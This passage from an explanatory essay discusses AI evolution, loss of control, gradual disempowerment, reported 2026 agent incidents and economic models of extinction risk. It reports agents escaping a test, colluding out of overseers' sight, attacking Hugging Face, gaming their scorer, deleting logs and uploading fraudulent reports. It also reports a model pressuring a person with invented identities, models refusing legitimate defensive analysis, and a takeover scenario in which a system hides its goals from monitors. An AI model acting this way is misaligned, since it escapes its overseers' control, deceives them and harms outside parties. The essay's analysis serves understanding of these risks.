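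Evaluators could prevent this by catching just over 8 per cent of the disguised systems in each round. Control therefore does not have to be perfect in this example, although Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for absolute and complete control of replication. Their demand makes more sense if the disguise can evolve, because each improvement would lower the share of systems that evaluators catch, until that share fell below the threshold.

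Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that nobody controls the breeding when developers publish their models for anyone to copy and modify. Hobbyists, criminals and advertising platforms then select for different things. Boudry answers that people bred most crops and dogs this way, through thousands of separate decisions, and that the variety of aims makes it less likely that all the lines will turn selfish. He adds that if a criminal breeds a dangerous system, the harm comes from human intentions. His point about variety is persuasive as long as people go on deciding which systems to copy. It fails if even one line can spread without those decisions, because one such line is enough to start a feral population.

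Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary, which PNAS published in July with a reply. He thought the April paper overstated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited two studies, one in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt and one in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They conceded that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but said that it makes a transition to an ecosystem possible. They had compared the threat to the virus behind Covid-19, but granted that the virus had first evolved in wild animals, while evolvable AI may be only at its first steps.

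Boudry concedes it is plausible that self-replicating AI will escape or that someone will release it on purpose, and that it would then be very hard to eradicate. *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the reply, endorses a ban on releasing such agents. It also accepts that people will probably have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, without understanding the mechanisms inside, as dog breeders did with dogs for millennia. But unlike a dog, an AI system might change its behaviour because it has recognised a test.

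They still disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues believe that it already gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry calls it only the appearance of deception. He argues that a disguised moth leaves more offspring if its disguise works, whereas fooling people has no effect on the future copies of a language model already in use. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that developers retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later versions. If they do, a model's influence on later versions depends partly on whether developers catch its deception, so selection would act to some extent on how well the model hides it.

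They also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Under this principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Boudry objects that refusing a technology can also do harm. His examples include the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which Covid-19 caused far more often than the vaccine did. He accepts that irreversible catastrophes may deserve a stricter rule, but doubts that machine learning experts are the right people to judge whether a machine would have interests of its own.

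Even if AI went feral, Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software has caused no true catastrophe. But parasites usually need living hosts, so the comparison would lose its force once machines no longer needed people. Boudry recognises one exception, the large mammals that prehistoric humans drove to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than those hunters because it would have to compete with domesticated AI that people could use against it. Human safety would then depend on domesticated AI staying loyal while growing strong enough to win.

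### Merging into one individual

Hendrycks and his critics treat humans and AI as separate populations. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have considered whether the two might become a single evolutionary individual. Something similar has happened several times in the history of life. Well over a billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and its descendants are the mitochondria that supply energy to the cells of animals and plants. Mitochondria can no longer live alone, and selection now acts largely on the whole cell or organism.

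Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Writing, for example, changed how people store information but did not create a new unit of selection. For humans and AI to become an individual in the evolutionary sense, selection would have to act on the two together. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, describes the proposal as a question of whether cooperation, division of labour and aligned interests could eventually produce such an individual.

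At present humans and AI do not reproduce together. Companies copy models whether or not anyone has children, and a customer can switch models in an afternoon. An assistant that parents handed down to their children would link the two kinds of reproduction more closely, particularly if it had learned from the family for decades and if families with better assistants raised more children. The microbes that merged had each lived independently, whereas AI began as a product. AI could become a rival first if it gained independence before its reproduction became tied to that of humans, and it might remain a tool if it never became independent.

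A merger would reduce the conflict between humans and AI because each would depend on the other's survival, but it would not necessarily end the conflict. In some plants, mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. Because these mitochondria pass only through the seeds, the loss of pollen doesn't hinder their own spread, but it harms the plant's other genes. A merger also would not guarantee that humans kept control. Human mitochondria retain only 37 genes because their ancestors lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus. If humans took a similar role, they would survive but decide little. Shi adds that an evolutionary individual made of people and AI might reproduce as a unit, but would need further organisation to think as one.

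### Evidence that selection had slipped from human hands

For AI to evolve beyond human control, it would have to copy itself, the copies would have to differ from one another, and the traits of the more successful copies would have to carry over to later ones. Self-copying alone would not show that this had begun. Neither would an escape from a test environment, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

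Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed a way to look for the necessary conditions. They would have assessors check five properties of an AI agent together with its surrounding software:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its instructions, memories or code persist in later instances
- whether it has ways of changing them
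- whether rewards, sales or the need to evade removal favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers

Rana and Singh want assessors to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They also want developers to record what instructions, memories, tools and merged models are descended from, and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own.

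A system can have several of these properties while people still control selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite, takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry points out that its designers chose the coding problems that largely determine which agents are used to make new versions.

The clearest sign that people had lost control of selection would be a trait that becomes more common while they are trying to eliminate it. Doctors recognise antibiotic resistance this way, when the resistant share of the bacteria rises after treatment. With AI, investigators would have to find copies running on computers without the owners' permission and trace them to earlier copies. They would then have to show that the variants best at avoiding deletion made up a larger share after each clean-up.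 They would also have to rule out the possibility that a person was secretly writing the improvements, which would be difficult without the kind of records Rana and Singh recommend.

People could also lose control of selection without any system escaping. Suppose several companies tried to remove the same trait, such as a tendency to resist shutdown, but it kept returning because models with the trait earned more. Employees would still approve every release, but the market would determine which traits survived. One could test for this when a company withdraws a profitable model on safety grounds. If customers soon moved to rivals' models with the same fault, and did so repeatedly after such withdrawals, the companies would no longer be choosing which traits survived in any useful sense.

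Evidence of either kind takes time to accumulate. Observers could detect a rising share of evasive copies only after the population had survived several attempts to remove it. By Boudry's own account, it would probably be too late to eradicate the population by then.

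## When control is lost for good

If nobody could eradicate a population of AI systems, whether humans had lost control of their future would depend on how much people could still achieve while that population existed. People have never eradicated rats or influenza, and they still build cities and run hospitals.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it. Reliability excludes luck, so winning a lottery is not control either. Writers on AI usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. Under the paper's definition, people lose control when they can no longer reach their own goals, which can happen without any machine gaining control. For example,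 a flood of AI-generated fake evidence could leave a court unable to reach sound verdicts, even though the software would have no power over the judges.

Humans could get everything they want and still lack control. Successors might grant every human wish for centuries, but humans could not rely on that if the successors could stop whenever they liked. Mountain gorillas are in that position today, because people protect them but could choose to stop.

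### What control requires

Chin and colleagues name four requirements: the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to respond, and subsystems whose goals fit those of the whole.

Being able to change goals matters as much as being able to set them. A traveller who learns that the road to the airport has closed may lose the whole holiday by insisting on the original flight instead of booking a later one. No single body sets humanity's goals, but governments sometimes agree on shared ones, as they did with the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals. Extinction would end humanity's ability to set and change its goals. People could also give up that ability if they came to believe that machines should choose for them, and Chin and colleagues note growing support for the idea that AI should succeed humanity. Less obviously, people might keep pursuing a goal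 that no longer helped them. Economic growth has usually made people better off, so governments might keep promoting it even after most of it served machines.

In a control loop, people observe what is happening, decide what to do, intervene and then observe again. Humanity managed this with the ozone layer. Scientists found that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. With AI, the loop could break at any step. People might not see what AI systems were doing because other AI systems did the checking. They might see it and fail to agree on a response, or agree and find that they could not switch the systems off. Chin and colleagues are particularly concerned about war, where armies could hand both the decisions and the fighting to AI because each fears its enemies already have.

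Even a working loop fails if it is too weak or too slow. A heater that keeps a house warm in autumn may not be strong enough for a blizzard, and a powerful heater will respond too late if its thermostat takes a reading only once a day. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called the necessary capacity "requisite variety". Humanity gets much of it from doing things in many different ways, so that one shock rarely stops them all. AI may reduce that diversity. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses pay to use in their own software. If a few similar models make decisions that thousands of people used to make separately, many of the mistakes will happen at once.

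Finally, humanity's subsystems, such as its markets, governments and media, can work against what people want, just as drivers who steal parcels stop a delivery company from delivering them. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, which Chin and colleagues cite, switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, though one experiment on one platform cannot show that humanity's goals are drifting.

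### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

People often lose control and get it back, as a driver does after a skid. The point of no return is the moment after which nothing humans could do would restore their control. Two main accounts describe how humanity might reach it.

In the older account, people lose control suddenly. Developers train a very capable system whose goals differ from theirs. The system hides this from the people monitoring it by behaving well while the developers can still retrain it, because revealing its goals would ruin its chance of achieving them. Once it is strong enough to win, it disables whatever people could use against it, too quickly for them to respond. The point of no return might come before the visible takeover, for instance once the system has copied itself onto more computers than anyone could find.

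*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control for good without a deceptive system or a sudden jump in capability. Societies serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that economies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. AI could remove all of these needs.

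Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Firms produce what people want because people spend their wages on it. Competition pushes firms to replace staff with cheaper AI and to check its decisions less, as in Hendrycks's story about delegation. As wages shrink relative to output, production shifts towards what AI-run businesses buy, such as chips and electricity. People might still be richer than ever, through dividends or state payments, while having less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford food, land and energy.

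Culture has had a similar safeguard. A doctrine that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and consume most of what circulates, a harmful doctrine could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues point to a small early case. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce the same personality in models from other companies.

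States have needed some consent from the people who paid taxes, staffed offices and carried weapons, because those people could refuse to do so. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft and explain the laws, and the police could break up protests before they grew.

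These systems may not correct one another. Suppose wages fall and voters get the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This replaces lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against further restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

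The two routes can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. It would be easier for a hostile system to take over a country whose power grid and army already ran on AI.

### A service nobody can take back

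Suppose a country's hospitals employ 1,000 radiologists to read scans, then give the work to an AI system that does it well and cheaply. Each year 10 per cent of the remaining radiologists retire or fall out of practice, and nobody trains to replace them. Because scans are now cheap, doctors order 10 per cent more every year. Training a new radiologist costs $1 million. These numbers are only illustrative, but under them the cost of going back to human radiologists rises every year.

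| Years after the switch | Radiologists needed | Radiologists left | Cost of training the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 900 | $0.20 billion |
| 3 | 1,331 | 729 | $0.60 billion |
| 5 | 1,611 | 590 | $1.02 billion |
| 10 | 2,594 | 349 | $2.25 billion |

If the government would pay at most $1 billion to have people read scans again, it can still reverse the switch in the fourth year but not in the fifth. The hospitals make the switch permanent without deciding to, by renewing a contract that has worked well. By the tenth year each remaining radiologist would have to train more than six others, so even unlimited money could not restore the service quickly. A scandal might make the government willing to pay more, but a fault in the system is less likely to come to light when few people can read a scan.

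Companies that reverse automation early lose much less. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that, according to Klarna, did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna slowed its hiring, but service got worse, particularly in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to hire people again. Customers had noticed the decline, and training new agents doesn't take years.

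Skills can also disappear before AI is ready to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when people stop training for work they expect machines to take over. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Fortunately, hospitals kept training radiologists, whom they still need.

Humanity could recover from losing one service, but restoring a service takes teachers, administrators and money from the rest of society, and these become harder to find as more services are lost. Humanity could then pass the point of no return without anyone noticing. According to Chin and colleagues, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. The ship took more than two and a half hours to sink, and many passengers at first saw no reason to leave it.

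In the gradual route, the usual indicators might look encouraging, because output would rise and crime might fall. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. They suggest tracking other measures, such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. These could show that people were losing influence, but not how much more they could lose before the loss became permanent. This makes the choice hard to weigh beforehand, because the gradual route may contain no single decision, and people could pass the last safe moment before any superintelligence exists.

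### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face in July. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* summarises the review by the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were looking for ways to trick the program that scored their tests. A security adviser quoted in the article attributed the trouble to researchers setting the agents about 200 impossible tasks.

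Hugging Face contained the attack with help from GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model. According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), the leading American models had refused to analyse the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation and closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It later paused some training.

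Other cases varied widely in seriousness. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government server and wrote its own files there, which led to a forensic investigation. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic struggled to get the model to change course even after telling it that real people were involved. A smaller Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website, where the tip ended up as spam.

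The number of such cases is unclear. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may be trivial. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which the state alleges more than 80 losses of control in testing.

People recovered control in the cases that developers have described most fully. The Hugging Face agents were trying to score well on a test, not to take power, and they had begun on OpenAI's own computers. Chin and colleagues distinguish failures that die down from failures that grow, and this one died down. It helped to have different systems to fall back on, since a defender with access only to the leading American models would have had a harder time. But the defenders used one AI system to stop others, so people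 already depended on AI to regain control.

Monitoring of OpenAI's agents worked badly. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents broke into one system after another for two months before anyone realised. Some worked out how to alter or delete records of their actions. When METR used AI models to analyse the incident, the models often accepted the agents' justifications. OpenAI also limited METR's review to the week of the attack on Hugging Face.

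Later disclosures follow the same pattern. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's reporting page, most of them from May or June but identified or published months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government site that had blocked its request, and the AI system grading its work did not consistently flag this. In another, on 6 October, the model responsible for checking results tried to upload fraudulent reports.

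These incidents are therefore better evidence about detection than about when loss of control becomes permanent. A list of incidents can include only agents that people eventually caught, and people regained control of these. They could recover from a two-month delay with agents of this ability, but a more capable system could use that time to make itself much harder to remove.

### Doubts about control itself

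Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in degrees. Nobody has complete control, and a shepherd can move a flock without directing each sheep. A gradual loss of control could still pass a point of no return, because gradual changes can cross thresholds. Fishing gradually reduced the cod off Newfoundland, and decades after Canada closed the fishery in 1992, the stock was still far below its old size. Because control comes in degrees, humans might pass several such points at different times. They could lose the power to direct the economy long before they lost the power to feed themselves.

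People have had at least some control over some things, since they saved the ozone layer and eradicated smallpox. But nobody planned the industrial revolution, and some social theorists call control over politics a fantasy. Even if people never controlled civilisation at all, AI could still take away the protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe. However badly an economy or a government treated people, it could not do without them entirely.

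*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is a weakness, because a society in serious decline might also struggle to keep building better machines, or might turn against them. Institutions also adapt. Industrialisation brought terrible factories, and then trade unions and safety laws. But workers won those laws partly by striking, and a strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs workers. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived. Both examples suggest that people can adapt to AI if they act while others still depend on them, but may not be able to later.

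The last objection is moral. Nyholm (2023), in *A new control problem?*, argues that wanting complete control over humanoid robots may be bad in itself, because it represents one person controlling another. If an AI system is more like an extension of its user, controlling it could count as self-control, which may be a virtue. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems one day have desires and matter morally, shaping those desires to make them willing servants would impair their autonomy. He sees this as a reason against creating such servants, though other reasons could outweigh it. Making AI friendly would not avoid the objection, since Nyholm counts aligning a system's values with human ones as a partial form of control.

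People can control their own futures without owning or controlling their neighbours, because they can rely on laws and neither side can easily overpower the other. Superior artificial minds would remove that balance, so humans might have to choose between dominating minds that deserve better and depending on their goodwill. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. If developers cannot avoid both, they have a reason not to create such minds, but this does not show that humans should give up control of their future to minds they have already made.

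## Putting the gains and the risk of extinction on one scale

Before people create minds that could take control of the future, they can weigh the possible gains, such as great wealth and much longer lives, against the possible losses, including everyone's death. Economists already compare money with small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each demand an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying on the job, their employers pay $10 million for each expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and governments use it to decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

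### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, extended this reasoning to the end of humanity. Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his working paper appeared in the American Economic Review: Insights in 2024. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* each year, but each year of using it carries a probability *δ* that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use it. Let *u*(*c*) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming an amount *c* in a year, and let being dead count as zero. Then

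expected utility = (chance of surviving *T* years) × *u*(consumption after *T* years of growth).

Using the AI for one more year costs about *δ* × *u*(*c*), the utility people would lose times the chance of losing it. It gains about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *g* × *c* is the extra consumption and *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra dollar. Dividing both by *c* × *u*′(*c*) shows that another year is worthwhile as long as

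*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*, where *v* = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Jones estimates that *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about 6 for an average American today. A statistical life worth $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, comes to $250,000 a year, which is about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes. On this scale, society should keep using AI as long as the yearly risk of extinction multiplied by *v* is less than the growth gained.

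Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the long-run American rate. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, a year of AI brings a gain of 10 per cent of consumption and a risk equivalent to losing 6 per cent, so it is worth using. If the risk is 2 per cent, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent and society should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can measure such a risk finely enough to tell 1 per cent from 2.

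At an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, society should stop once *v* has risen from 6 to 10, because the cost then equals the gain. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so the value of life rises slowly and *v* reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 33 per cent.

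Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to describe how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a value of 1. At a value of 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. On a scale where being dead is 0 and an average American life today is 6, no amount of wealth could then raise well-being above 7. Under this assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4 per cent. At a value of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2 per cent.

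Jones also points out that rich and poor people would disagree. For someone who consumes $4,000 a year and has logarithmic utility, *v* is about 3.7, so a 2 per cent risk is as bad as losing 7.4 per cent of consumption and is worth taking for 10 per cent growth. By the same rule, this person would want to use the AI for 13 years, at a total risk of 23 per cent, while the average American would refuse to start. Anyone making a single calculation for humanity has to average over such people or choose between them.

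### A single gamble, and longer lives

A superintelligence might be dangerous mainly when people first launch it. Jones therefore built another model, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which launching still raises expected welfare:

risk cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare if AI succeeds).

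Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With successful AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately. In some versions AI also halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
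|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, longer life raises the cutoff far more than wealth does. In Jones's formula, the future without AI is worth 325 units of utility at a risk aversion of 2. Growth of 10 per cent raises this total to 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, because people are already close to the ceiling on yearly well-being. Halving mortality adds more years at nearly that ceiling, which raises the total to 458 with growth still at 10 per cent.

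Jones describes mortality gains as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change how likely people are to be alive, whereas extra consumption only improves the years they are already alive for. If AI could end poverty but do little about ageing, a cautious society should accept very little extinction risk to develop it.

Giving more weight to the future sharpens this contrast. Jones lowered the discount rate, the rate at which benefits count for less the later they come, and recalculated the cutoffs for infinite consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent without longer lives, because extinction would destroy a future that now counted for more. With mortality halved, it rose from 30 to 91 per cent. The rise is so large partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster for ever. To check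 this, Jones fixed the number of births and removed discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan still justified a risk of up to 50 per cent.

These models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people find the first much worse, and that counting this difference would lower the cutoffs. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it.

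### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about extinction from AI for more than two decades, but he also argues that people now alive might gain from taking a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die from the operation but will die fairly soon without it, and a successful one would bring many more years in better health. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a healthy person could simply put the gun down. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

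He takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effect on particular people, in this case those already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could give everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live for about another 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

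(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it also doubled the quality of life, the cutoff would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom's 97 per cent and Jones's 4.9 per cent differ mainly because Bostrom assumes a far larger gain in lifespan. In Jones's model, with 10 per cent growth and a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff would be about 50 per cent if success cut mortality to Bostrom's level. Most of the remaining gap comes from discounting, which makes the later centuries of a very long life count for little. Bostrom's assumptions give a cutoff of about 44 per cent once he discounts future years by 3 per cent annually.

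*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position between caution and boldness. It found that humanity might rationally accept a few per cent risk of extinction, and that selfish people concerned with their own survival should accept more. This is worrying if a few people control the launch of AGI, because safer methods might encourage them to launch sooner.

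### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long humanity should wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of disaster, but about 2.5 per cent of the people who might have benefited die that year.

The table gives some of his results without discounting, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated with his formula, shows the risk that remains if people launch after the best wait.

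| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | No wait |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
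| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The percentages in the left-hand column are relative. A yearly fall of 10 per cent takes a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. At that pace, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 per cent. Another year of research would then add about 27 years to life expectancy by making disaster less likely, plus the year people live while waiting. But it would also subtract about 28 years, because some people would die before they could receive the treatment.

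Waits are short when safety research progresses very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the rate of progress is between these extremes. Most waits in the table are shorter than 15 years, but some end with a launch that most people would consider reckless. The rate of safety progress matters a great deal, but nobody knows what it is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how to pace AI under this uncertainty.

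Bostrom then changes his assumptions one at a time. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens many of the waits. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no safety progress, for example, the answer changes from launching immediately to never launching. Assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good shortens the waits again.

Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To allow for this, he values a life of *x* years at *x* to the power of 0.74, an exponent he takes from studies in health economics. Doubling a lifespan then raises its value by only 67 per cent, so the coin flip is a bad bet. The adjustment makes the waits somewhat longer. But the studies measured how people trade years within ordinary lifespans, and nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. With an exponent of 0.1, the cutoff in the simple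 model would fall from 97 per cent to 30.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before developers can build the system from a later pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down as they run out of easy discoveries. He sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many scenarios people would benefit if developers could build the system sooner, and the best pause before wide deployment often lasts months or a few years.

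The pause is more useful if developers can test the system. Bostrom supposes that they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely, and that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a single test at the outset would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 per cent. They could launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. However, this assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail. A system that hid its goals until after the launch would pass, and a run of good results would make people more confident about a dangerous system.

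The best time to launch also differs between people. If AI would add 20 years to every life, someone with 8 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 71 per cent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only below 22 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If people have had a full life by about 70, the opposite follows, because the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose most of a full life. Bostrom rejects this view, which he thinks seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness that a successful superintelligence might cure.

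His analysis leaves out future generations and the moral status of digital minds, among other things. He also cautions that nobody can simply choose the launch date, and that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or countries. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In a note at the start of the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

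### The critics' replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers these limits inadequate. He calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as merely following from an assumption. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for a later paper, which might come too late. He fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally.

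Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. If someone asked ordinary people what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would reject the question, and would certainly not answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He thinks it would be an extreme form of paternalism to gamble with their lives on the grounds that they have misunderstood their own interests. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent.

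Online readers of the paper raised a similar objection to the surgery comparison. A surgeon asks what the patient wants, whereas Bostrom's calculation counts only the length and quality of life. People may also want to live in a society they understand, or want their children to be happy and the world to continue after them. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours haste, and that AI might help people understand the world better. His answer is weaker on the wish for humanity to continue. People alive today can hold that wish, so counting it doesn't require giving weight to people who don't yet exist.

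One reader reworked Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and found that even this modest sacrifice changes the results greatly. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, for example, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 9.4 years. People willing to make that sacrifice could wait almost 20 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent.

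Others complained that the choice of moral view had settled the answer in advance. They argued that if only living people count, and only AI can make them live for centuries, then they should gamble heavily on AI. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and deserves study by itself. His earlier papers had mostly worked out what follows from caring about future people. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. This is true, but spending little on distant generations is very different from not caring whether there will be any.

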